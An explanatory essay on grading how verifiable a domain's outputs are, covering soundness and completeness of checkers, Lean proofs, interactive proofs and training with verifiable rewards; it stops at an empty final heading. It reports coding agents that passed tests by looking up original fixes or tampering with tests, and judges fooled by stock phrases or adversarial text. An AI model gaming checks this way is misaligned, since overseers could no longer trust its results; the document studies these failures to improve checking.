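# Dimensions for grading how verifiable a domain's outputs are

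## What it means for an output to be checkable

Verifiability is the degree to which someone can establish that a piece of work is right without taking its maker's word for it. A long multiplication and a completed Sudoku grid are highly verifiable. A recommendation on pension policy is much less so, because two experienced pension economists may still disagree about it after a government has followed it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have long studied highly verifiable work. Interest in less verifiable work has grown with AI systems, which learn most readily where a program can mark their answers, and which produce work that people must decide whether to use.

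Suppose a student hands in a mathematical proof, written in a computer language called Lean, and an essay on the causes of the French Revolution. The student is the *producer*, a role an AI system could also fill, and the proof and the essay are the *outputs*. A *checker* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output. Here, a program that comes with Lean checks the proof, and a teacher marks the essay. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, proposed studying people, programs and whole communities as different types of checkers.

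The *specification* is the written or coded criterion that the checker is supposed to apply. For the proof, it is the statement of the theorem in Lean, and for the essay, it is the marking scheme. The *intended standard* is what the people who asked for the work actually want, which may differ from the specification. For example, a school wants students who can weigh evidence, but its marking scheme may give points for citing three sources.

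### What Lean checks, and what a teacher checks

Mathematicians ordinarily skip routine steps in their proofs and rely on trained readers to fill the gaps. Hales's *Formal Proof* (2008) defines a *formal proof* as one that traces every logical inference back to the fundamental axioms of mathematics and supplies all the steps between. Proofs of nontrivial theorems have so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer. A *proof checker* is a program that checks these steps, and a *proof assistant* is the larger tool in which people write the proof and run the checker.

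Lean, designed by Leonardo de Moura and first released in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, explains to outsiders how it works. A user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, checks the derivation, and if a step lacks a justification the file does not compile, much as an ordinary program that adds a number to a word does not compile. The kernel contains very little mathematics. The real numbers, the integrals and the known theorems about them are in a library, Mathlib, whose entries have all passed the kernel already. A user can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", but Lean prints a warning and records the gap against every theorem that depends on it.

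Coretto's smallest example shows how detailed a Lean proof must be. Lean defines addition on the natural numbers by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) is (*n* + *m*) + 1. The equation *n* + 0 = *n* is therefore true by definition, but 0 + *n* = *n* needs a proof by induction. It holds when *n* is 0, and if it holds for some *n*, then 0 + (*n* + 1) = (0 + *n*) + 1 = *n* + 1, so it holds for the next number. Almost any human reader would let an author treat the two equations as the same fact, but Lean's kernel accepts the second only with a proof like this one.

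A proof checker verifies the derivation, but it can't tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In the Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration that settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another, contributors could pool their proofs because Lean had checked every one. Yet Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Equational Theories Project* that a verified proof of a badly stated theorem is mathematically meaningless, and that only human review catches the bad statement.

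*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra to translate a proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. This is true, but the user's proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot found the right factorisation and returned a proof that compiles. The Lean proof is correct, but it is no evidence that the user's argument is.

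In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues find larger mismatches of this kind in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. OpenAI released the proof in September 2026 with a Lean version attached. In one lemma, the written text bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Saying that "the proof" has been checked is therefore ambiguous, because Lean has verified the theorem but a reader still needs to check the written argument.

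A teacher grading essays has no equivalent of a kernel. The marking scheme may ask for a clear line of argument, but two teachers may interpret that phrase differently, and the same teacher may interpret it differently from one day to the next. A student who knows the teacher's tastes can write to suit them. But unlike the kernel, the teacher can notice that the student has misread the question or answered a better one.

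### The same subject with a different checker

The history of the four-colour theorem suggests that verifiability belongs to individual outputs rather than to a whole subject such as mathematics. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof by Robertson and colleagues relied on a computer, and anyone who accepted it had to trust that computation. In 2004 Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof of the same theorem in the proof assistant Coq, and Hales judged the result one of the most meticulously verified proofs in history. By contrast, F. Almgren's 1,728-page paper in geometric measure theory had only human readers, and Hales reckoned that working through it in a year would be good luck.

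An answer key also makes correct answers to simpler questions much easier to recognise, without changing which answers are correct. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates what makes an answer correct, which depends only on the problem and the answer, from what a checker gets to see, which may include privileged information such as a key. Without that distinction, "verifiable" can mean almost nothing. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts a task as fully verifiable when the question fixes a single right answer, since a checker can then simply compare the output with that answer. The paper adds that computing the answer may be intractable, in which case this checker is of no use.

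How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one also depends on what shortcuts people have found and whether the checker knows them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check other models' solutions, found that some tasks are easier to verify than others of similar difficulty. For example, solving a large Sudoku grid can take exponentially long, but checking a finished one is quick. The product of two matrices can also be checked quickly, by a method known since the 1970s, although the paper gives it as a task with no such shortcut. The checker multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, this takes about *n*² operations, compared with about *n*³ for the schoolbook method of multiplying, and each repetition catches a wrong product at least half the time.

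How checkable an output is also depends on the model that produced it. In the same study, the benefit of having a model screen answers was essentially uncorrelated with how well models solved the task when each model checked its own work, but clearly positively correlated when a different model did the checking. A check can also become unreliable as producers get stronger. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained coding agents to repair real software and used tests to decide whether each repair worked. Some agents learned to pass by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. After the team filtered out badly posed tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour, the rate of such passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks. A weaker agent would not have found these shortcuts, so the tests alone would have looked adequate.

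So a grade for "programming" or "history" is shorthand for a grade that applies to a particular kind of work, the checkers available for it at a given date, and the producers whose outputs they check.

### Why people grade verifiability

Much of the current interest in checkable outputs comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, and a program checks whether each answer is correct, in place of a human rater or a model trained to imitate one. Correct answers receive a fixed reward, wrong ones receive nothing, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

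*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, shows what "verifiable" meant in practice. An output earned a reward of 10 if it was correct and 0 if not, and training maximised the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training set held about 30,000 prompts. Half were school and competition mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with a key. The other half were instructions with constraints that a short program could test. This stage of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a grade-school mathematics benchmark from 84.3 to 87.6, but raised its average over all benchmarks only from 64.4 to 64.8.

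For the mathematics problems, the checker assessed only the final answer, so a right answer that came from bad reasoning earned the full reward. By December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described the method in a review as the major new stage in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method applies only where someone can check outputs objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

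Grades can also help people decide which output to rely on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that people can safely hand a task to an AI system, even without understanding how it works, if the system costs less than the wage for that task and the human cost of verifying the result is low enough. The paper's warning example is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

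Grades also affect who can oversee whom. Lean's kernel can check proofs that it could not have found. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that this is attractive for supervising capable AI because a proof checker cannot be swayed by flattery. Human overseers are less dependable, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this in its error bound. If a false statement passes a properly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the human performs the check properly with probability at least *c*, then a false statement passes the human's actual check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). This bound counts every slip as a possible pass. The paper states its conditions for a fixed task and a verifier with given information and resources, so a result about one overseer does not carry over to another who knows less or has less time.

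### Two published lists

Two short lists have shaped how AI researchers discuss verifiability. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei tied the ease of training to five properties of the task.

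1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Karpathy's list followed in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced. Karpathy thought that how far an AI can practise a task depends on how verifiable the task is, and that practice needs an environment with three features.

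1. Resettable: the system can start a new attempt.
2. Efficient: it can make a lot of attempts.
3. Rewardable: some automated process can reward any given attempt.

Wei's list has no counterpart to resettability, which is a property of the task more than of the checker. For example, a chess program can start another game, but a finance ministry cannot rerun last year's budget.

Keles objects to the strong form of the law with the example of prime factorisation. Checking a proposed factorisation takes one multiplication, yet a model gains little from practising on large numbers, because a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is. The objection is fair against the strong form but less damaging to Wei's list, which already includes the continuous reward that factoring lacks. It shows that an output can be easy to verify without being easy to learn from.

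Both lists describe good conditions for training, but they are incomplete as general accounts of checkability. Neither covers how often a checker accepts bad work when the producer is searching for bad work that will pass. Suppose an automatic essay marker scores length and vocabulary, and its marks on last year's essays closely matched the teachers'. It is fast and scalable, has low noise on those essays and ranks them finely. It also meets all three of Karpathy's conditions. Once the students find out how it works, padded nonsense starts to get top marks, because the marker's low noise held only for essays that nobody wrote to fool it.

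Both lists also leave out who can run the check. A hospital might automatically test a diagnostic program against its own patient records in seconds, and repeat the test thousands of times. Everyone without access to the records has to trust the hospital. This matters a great deal to a regulator or a patient, though it makes no difference to training the program inside the hospital.

Writers on verifiability differ in how well they address the gap between a specification and the intended standard. Karpathy's condition requires some automated reward but leaves open whether it rewards the right thing. Wei's criteria do better, because objective truth and low noise both refer to the quality of the solution itself, but they don't separately cover the step of writing the standard down. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, distinguishes verifiable tasks from well-specified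 ones. A task is verifiable if a program can catch errors and accept correct solutions with near certainty, and well-specified if two experts, reading only the description, would write checkers that pass the same solutions. Keles doubts that two people would ever write the same tests for a real system, and concludes that correctness is ultimately subjective. That conclusion is too strong for arithmetic but seems about right for most commercial software.

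*The Verification Horizon* fills two of the gaps. It grades a checker on scalability, faithfulness (how much of the user's intent the signal reflects) and robustness (whether the verdicts stay reliable as the producer trains against them). It finds that most existing checkers have only two of these qualities. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but strong producers can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale. The pattern is similar in robotics, where *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, finds that the checks that are easiest to obtain tend to be the least credible.

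Trade-offs like these are hard to express on a single scale. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a number between 0 and 1 for how far a program can check the output. That may be enough for the paper's purpose, which is to estimate how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, but it cannot distinguish a check that uses few resources and is easy to fool from one that uses many and is hard to fool.

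The phrase "hard to verify" means only that a task lacks something needed to check it easily, and some people who work on these questions object that it does not name a natural kind. A drug may be hard to verify because the trial is very expensive, a forecast for 2050 because its outcome is not yet known, a claim about secret documents because few people may read them, and a poem because readers do not agree on what would make it good. More money would solve the first of these problems but not the last. Someone who expects AI to master checkable work first should therefore expect it to master tasks that are expensive to check long before tasks that have no agreed standard.

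Eight properties distinguish these cases. Agreement between judges is evidence about these properties rather than one of them, and it can mislead because the judges may all make the same mistake.

- Soundness: the checker accepts no output, or very few, that fail the specification.
- Completeness: the checker rejects no output, or very few, that meet the specification.
- Worst-case soundness: soundness survives a producer that searches for outputs the checker wrongly accepts.
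- Coverage: how much of the intended standard the specification captures.
- Cost: what one verdict takes in money, labour and computing.
- Delay: the time between producing an output and getting a verdict on it.
- Public verifiability: anyone can run the check, with no need to trust the producer or an appointed expert.
- Decomposability: the verdict on the whole follows from verdicts on small parts that people or programs can check separately.

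## Soundness and completeness as separate properties of a checker

In the strictest sense, a checker is *sound* if every output it accepts meets the specification, and *complete* if it accepts every output that meets the specification.

Both definitions take the specification as given. When Lean's kernel accepts a proof of a badly stated theorem, the fault is in the specification, so it counts as a failure of coverage rather than a soundness error.

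Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. A teacher who fails every essay never passes a bad one, but the grades don't show which essays are good. Calling a checker sound therefore means little without also reporting how much good work it accepts.

Few checkers outside formal proof are perfectly sound or perfectly complete, so rates are usually more informative. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad outputs the checker accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of good outputs it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of the checkers used to train language models, combines them in a single number, *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. A checker that accepts everything or rejects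 everything has a *J* of 0, and so does a coin toss, which accepts half of the good outputs and half of the bad.

*J* is good for spotting a useless checker, but it doesn't show which kind of error a checker tends to make. In one code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, two error-prone checkers both had a *J* of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when trained on the checker whose errors were mostly rejections of correct code, and 14.6 when trained on the one whose errors were mostly acceptances of incorrect code. With no checking errors, it scored 20.8.

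### Two checkers and 1,000 outputs

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are good. Checker A is strict and Checker B is lenient.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 1% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 40% | 2% |
| Good outputs accepted | 60 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 9 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Accepted outputs that are good | 87% | 52% |
| Rejected outputs that are bad | 96% | 99.8% |

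The trustworthy verdicts are A's acceptances and B's rejections. An output that A accepts is probably good, while the chance for one that B accepts is barely better than even. Only 2 of the 812 outputs B rejected are good, whereas A rejected 40 good ones. A's figure of 96% is less impressive than it may look, because 90% of the outputs were bad before anyone checked them.

A is the better choice for someone who has to use the accepted outputs without rechecking them, even though B has a much higher *J* (0.88 versus 0.59).

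Under the general rule in *Odds Law* (2026), the odds that an accepted output is good equal the odds before the check multiplied by the ratio of the true acceptance rate to the false acceptance rate. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9. For A, the multiplier is 60% divided by 1%, or 60, so the odds after acceptance are 60 to 9. For B, it is 98% divided by 10%, or 9.8, so the odds are about 1.1 to 1.

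The quality of the accepted outputs therefore depends on how many of the submitted outputs are good, as well as on the checker. If half of the 1,000 outputs were good, 91% of B's acceptances would be good, with no change in B. If only 10 were good, fewer than half of A's acceptances would be good.

If several checks run in a row make their errors independently, their pass rates multiply. Four independent checks, each as lenient as B, would together pass about 92 of the 100 good outputs and, on average, less than one bad one, which is far better than A. But if all four had the same blind spot, the same 90 bad outputs would pass every check. Independence is hard to get in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

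### Interactive proofs, and why repetition helps

In the 1980s computer scientists gave soundness and completeness a probabilistic meaning in the theory of *interactive proofs*. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has limited computing time, does not trust the prover, and can toss coins to decide what to ask. By the usual convention, the system is complete if an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3. It is sound if no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3.

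The verifier can improve on these guarantees by repeating the whole exchange with fresh coin tosses and taking the majority verdict. A false claim then passes only if more than half of the runs accept it, while on average no more than a third do. The chance of this is at most 26% with 3 runs and at most 12% with 11. By a standard bound, it is no more than *e*^(−*n*/18) after *n* runs, so 251 runs bring it below one in a million. The same calculation applies to rejecting a true claim, so repetition reduces both errors.

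Taking the majority matters. If the verifier instead required all ten runs to accept, a false claim would pass with probability at most 1 in 59,049, but a true claim that passes each run with probability 2/3 would pass less than 2% of the time. The independence of the runs matters too. Fresh coin tosses provide it in an interactive proof, but a referee who reads the same paper ten times may miss the same gap each time. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) presents the chance of error as a tradeoff of using these systems, with an explicit bound that repetition lowers.

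Furer, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that any kind of claim with an interactive proof also has one with perfect completeness, in which the verifier always accepts true claims. Requiring perfect soundness is much more restrictive. According to Goldreich's (2003) summary, perfectly sound interactive proofs exist only for NP, the class of problems in which every true claim has a short certificate that anyone can check quickly without tossing coins. For example, a completed grid certifies that a Sudoku has a solution.

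A system can be perfectly complete without being perfectly sound. In a classic example, a prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network with the dots renamed. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, renames its dots at random, and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and guesses right half the time. After 20 rounds, the probability that a false claim survives is below one in a million, though it never reaches zero.

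### Bug finders often swap the two words

People who know these terms from software engineering may know them the other way round, because tools there make different kinds of claims. Smaragdakis explains in *From Soundiness to Soundness* that an analysis is sound when whatever it claims is true. A verifier, which certifies that a program has no faults of a certain kind, is therefore sound if it misses none. A bug finder reads or runs a program and lists suspected faults. If it claims only that the listed faults are real, it is sound when it raises no false alarms. Smaragdakis writes that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder", since both catch every fault of the kind they check for.

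"Sound" is commonly used in two conflicting senses. The lecture slides *Program Analysis* call a tool sound if it finds all the bugs in a category. A coding-standards page from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) calls a tool sound if it raises no false alarms, and complete if it finds every violation. If the program is the output and a clean report counts as acceptance, the slides match the usage for proofs and the SEI page reverses it. "False positive" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean a false alarm from a bug finder or a wrong mathematics answer marked correct. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

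Absolute soundness, meaning that an analysis misses nothing, is also rarer in this field than its papers suggest. According to Smaragdakis, no practical analysis that tries to capture every possible behaviour of a whole program is sound. Programming languages let a program load new code, or choose a component by name, while it is running, and an analysis cannot practically follow all of this. Proofs of soundness usually apply to a simplified language that leaves these features out. Smaragdakis's remedy was an analysis that gives an answer only where it can guarantee one, which it did for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs.

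### Which verdict carries weight

When a checker's two error rates differ greatly, one of its verdicts is much more reliable than the other, and the logical form of the claim often determines which.

Some claims are that something exists, such as a solution to a Sudoku or a proof of a theorem. One valid example establishes such a claim, so a checker's acceptance is conclusive, but rejecting a Sudoku grid that breaks a rule shows only that this grid is wrong. Other claims cover every case, such as the claim that a program gives the right output for every input or that all swans are white. One failing input or one black swan refutes such a claim, so a rejection is conclusive, but no number of successes can establish it.

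A rejection is only as reliable as the test or observation behind it. A faulty instrument can appear to refute a true theory, and a faulty test can fail a correct program. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that language models wrote for software repairs. The tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference repair.

A program can also move from one group to the other. If someone writes a formal proof that the program meets its specification on every input, users can rely on a proof checker's acceptance of that proof instead of on a sample of inputs.

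A rejected proof gives little information about whether the theorem is true, which is usually what people want to know. Lean's kernel is very reliable, but it checks only the proof in the file. For example, Lean correctly rejects a proof of 0 + *n* = *n* that leaves out the induction, even though the theorem is true. To refute a theorem, someone has to prove its negation, for example by finding a counterexample. A long, fruitless search for a proof does not refute it either, because the search may have stopped too soon, and some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms.

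People who build automated theorem provers accept this imbalance. *Motivation for Verifying Derivations*, from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for such provers, says that failure to complete a derivation is unavoidable with finite resources but tolerable, while soundness is typically "mission critical".

The imbalance also limits what training can reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a setting in which a model answers whether a goal is derivable and attaches a certificate to support its answer. If the model answers "derivable" and its proof fails, it may have botched the proof of a derivable goal or bluffed about an underivable one. The checker rejects the proof in both cases, so a reward that depends only on the checker must be the same for both. Penalizing the bluff more than the botched proof requires already knowing whether the goal is derivable.

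### How checkers err in practice

Rule-based checkers that compare mathematical answers with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, after finding that these agreed closely with human ones. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.99. Each checker's *recall*, the share of right answers it accepts, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93. One of the right answers rejected was 45°, where the key had π/4.

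Recall was lower on harder and more varied material, falling to 0.78 for one checker on a difficult mathematics dataset and to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. It also fell as the models became stronger, because only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. A checker that is complete enough for one model may therefore hold back a stronger one.

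The precision figure depends on how many answers were right to begin with, so error rates on a single benchmark give a cleaner comparison. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that wrongly rejected 10.4% and wrongly accepted nothing. A language model used as a checker on the same benchmark wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%. The language model had higher rates of both errors, so the difference between the two checkers was not a tradeoff.

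Not every rule-based checker fits the pattern. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, compared one that tidies up text with one that uses computer algebra. The text-based checker judged every input, and its errors were rejections of correct answers. The algebraic checker gave a verdict on only 87.3% of inputs, but all its verdicts on those inputs were right. However, when given answers that are off by one, it accepts all of them once the numbers reach 10,000, because it ignores small relative differences.

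Some learned checkers lean towards rejection instead. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted only 2.0% of bad responses but rejected 39.2% of good ones, making it similar to Checker A. They conclude that the direction of error depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on its family. Errors that a producer can learn to trigger are a separate danger that average error rates do not reveal.

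### One-sided verifiability

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call a checker *one-sided verifiable* if nearly everything it rejects is wrong, but a substantial share of what it accepts is wrong too. They measured three kinds of checker on the outputs of two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The first kind is public tests, the sample tests that come with a programming problem. The second is constraint checks, which confirm that the answer to a logic puzzle has the right format and uses permitted values. The third is a language model that looks for errors in a mathematical solution. The table gives percentages for the smaller model first, then the larger.

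| Benchmark | Checker | Wrong outputs that it flags | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 91.3 / 91.4 | 20.7 / 19.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 89.2 / 88.0 | 24.0 / 25.9 |
| TACO | Public tests | 87.9 / 82.5 | 64.5 / 66.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Constraint checks | 34.8 / 56.2 | 73.0 / 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench | Language model | 12.5 / 8.8 | 46.3 / 44.4 |

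Every output that the tests and constraint checks rejected was wrong, because they test only for things that any correct answer must have. The accuracy of the language model's rejections had to be measured, and about 96% to 97% of them were right.

A set of tests can do well in one column of figures and badly in the other. The public tests for TACO flag almost as many failures as those for CodeContests, yet most of the TACO programs that pass are wrong. This is because so few TACO programs were right before the check. The figures imply about 6% for the smaller model, compared with about 25% on CodeContests.

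The last row is the most worrying. The checker's rejections are nearly always right, so someone who audited only those would think it excellent, but it rejects so little that it accepts nearly everything. By the same arithmetic, about half of the smaller model's solutions were wrong before the check, and 46% of the accepted ones were still wrong.

Xu and colleagues then trained models using only the checker's rejections, which were its trustworthy verdicts. Their method makes rejected outputs less likely, especially on problems where some of the model's attempts passed, but unlike the usual method, it never rewards accepted outputs. For the smaller model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after the usual training and 52.9% after theirs. On single attempts at CodeContests, however, the usual method did better, reaching 37.2% compared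 with 26.9% for theirs. Learning only from rejections therefore seems to suit users who can sample many answers and pick out a right one, but it is a poor choice for those who will take the first answer.

### What perfect soundness can cost

A false rejection often does less harm than a false acceptance, because the producer can try again. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Verify to Amplify* about step-by-step reasoning, where later steps build on any error the checker accepts. But they also show that a checker that never accepts anything wrong can be extremely hard to learn.

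In their model, a learner starts with a finite list of candidate checkers. One of them is perfect, but the learner does not know which. Arguments arrive one at a time. The learner accepts each argument or says where it first goes wrong, and an expert then reveals the right verdict. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have agreed with the expert so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner drops the wrong candidates, which are at least half of those remaining. With 1,024 candidates this can happen at most 10 times, because ten halvings leave only the perfect one. In general, the maximum number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

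A learner that must be perfectly sound may accept an argument only if every remaining candidate accepts it, not just a majority, because any of them might be the perfect one. It can therefore err only by rejecting a correct argument, and each such mistake may rule out just one candidate. In the worst case, each candidate accepts every argument except one, and the exception is different for each. An adversary presents an argument that only one remaining candidate rejects. The learner has to reject it, the expert says it was correct, and the learner drops that candidate. With 1,024 candidates this can happen 1,023 times, so the worst-case number of mistakes grows linearly with the number of candidates.

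In this worst case, the difficulty disappears if the learner may make a single soundness mistake. The learner accepts everything until the expert corrects it, and the correction identifies the perfect candidate. For other lists of candidates, one such mistake may not be enough, but a small allowance still helps a great deal. For any list of 1,024, the bound given by Balcan and colleagues falls from 1,023 total mistakes to 44 if the learner may make one soundness mistake, and to 18 if it may make two.

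However, a learner can sometimes be perfectly sound while wrongly rejecting few solutions. For example, a learner might have to find out which of 20 conceivable moves are legal in a puzzle where a farmer ferries animals across a river in a small boat. There are 2²⁰ possible rulebooks, about a million. A learner that accepts only moves it knows to be legal is perfectly sound, and each time it wrongly rejects a solution, it learns a new legal move. Each new legal move rules out half of the remaining rulebooks, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes.

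## Average accuracy and resistance to a producer that optimizes against the checker

A false acceptance rate is an average over a collection of bad outputs, usually mistakes made by people or models that were trying to do the task. A checker that catches 99.9% of those mistakes may still accept one particular nonsensical output every time, and a producer that finds that output can submit it repeatedly.

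A checker has *worst-case soundness* if it stays sound even when the producer searches for bad outputs that pass. The relevant measure is then the acceptance rate of the worst output the producer can find, which can be much higher than the average for bad outputs. If there are 10²⁰ possible bad outputs and a checker accepts one in a billion of them, its average acceptance rate is very low, but a hundred billion bad outputs still pass.

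In the theory of interactive proofs, the limit on accepting false claims covers the worst case because it applies to every possible prover. Most figures for practical checkers are averages, and for language models that judge answers, the worst case can be much worse than the average. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the judges were given single symbols or stock opening phrases with no solution after them. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these on average, and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. In another study, researchers searched each judge's own likely outputs for text that would fool it, and pushed false acceptance above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That result is an upper bound, and more realistic additions to an answer raised false acceptance to at most 58%.

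An average measured with one producer also may not hold for another. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one.

### Trying again until something passes

A producer with enough tries can get a bad output past the checker without understanding how the checker works. If each bad output has a 0.1% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 bad outputs all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. After 5,000 tries, that chance is over 99%. To keep it to 1% over 1,000 tries, the checker could accept only about one bad output in 100,000.

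Cash machines limit PIN guesses because someone with unlimited tries would eventually find the right one. A random guess at a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which is safe enough if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses.

A producer that learns from each rejection gets past a checker more often than one that guesses without feedback. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that tried to get incorrect repairs past the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could revise.

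A checker's errors also limit accuracy when the producer isn't optimizing against it. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The user keeps asking for new answers until one passes. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and pass, but so do about 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 50% of the time. Getting one takes about 50 attempts on average. Running the model for longer doesn't improve accuracy, because every accepted answer has the same chance of being right. On a harder problem, where the model is right 0.1% of the time, only about 9% of accepted answers are right.

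If the checker gives scores, the user can raise the pass mark and sample more answers. This helps only to the extent that right answers are more likely than wrong ones to get the very highest scores. Suppose that, however high the mark, a right answer is at most 20 times as likely to reach it as a wrong one. If the model is right 1% of the time, the accuracy of the accepted answers then can't rise above about 17%. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result of this kind, which also shows that the ceiling can't be predicted from measurements made with few samples. A user who tests a checker on a few hundred answers learns very little about the top of its scale.

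### Random errors in training

Training also involves repeated attempts, but the producer changes along the way. How much harm a checker's errors do depends on whether the producer can learn to cause them.

Suppose a checker rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The usual training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so the training signal depends on the gap between these averages. The gap here is 0.5, and in general it is *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Random errors therefore weaken the signal without changing its direction, as long as *J* is positive. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

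*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that more computing can make up for a noisy checker if *J* is positive, but is wasted otherwise.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the trainers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though *J* was still 0.4, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

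Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems with three tests each. They reversed every test result in randomly chosen batches, each made up of attempts at one problem. The average score on new problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the score after training with correct tests when 20% of batches were reversed, fell by about 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The experiments were small, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

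Reversing a whole batch is a mild kind of error. It exactly reverses the lesson from that batch, so if it happens to 20% of batches, correct lessons still outnumber reversed ones by four to one. Errors in single attempts or single tests also distort the comparisons within a batch. At a rate of 10%, these errors lowered Qwen3 8B's best score by about 4 points, compared with about 1 point for whole-batch errors, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

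Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Real tests gave a best score of 0.900, and the score before training was 0.487. The phrase "good enough" in the paper's title therefore describes the larger judge much better than the smaller one.

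### An experiment with planted errors

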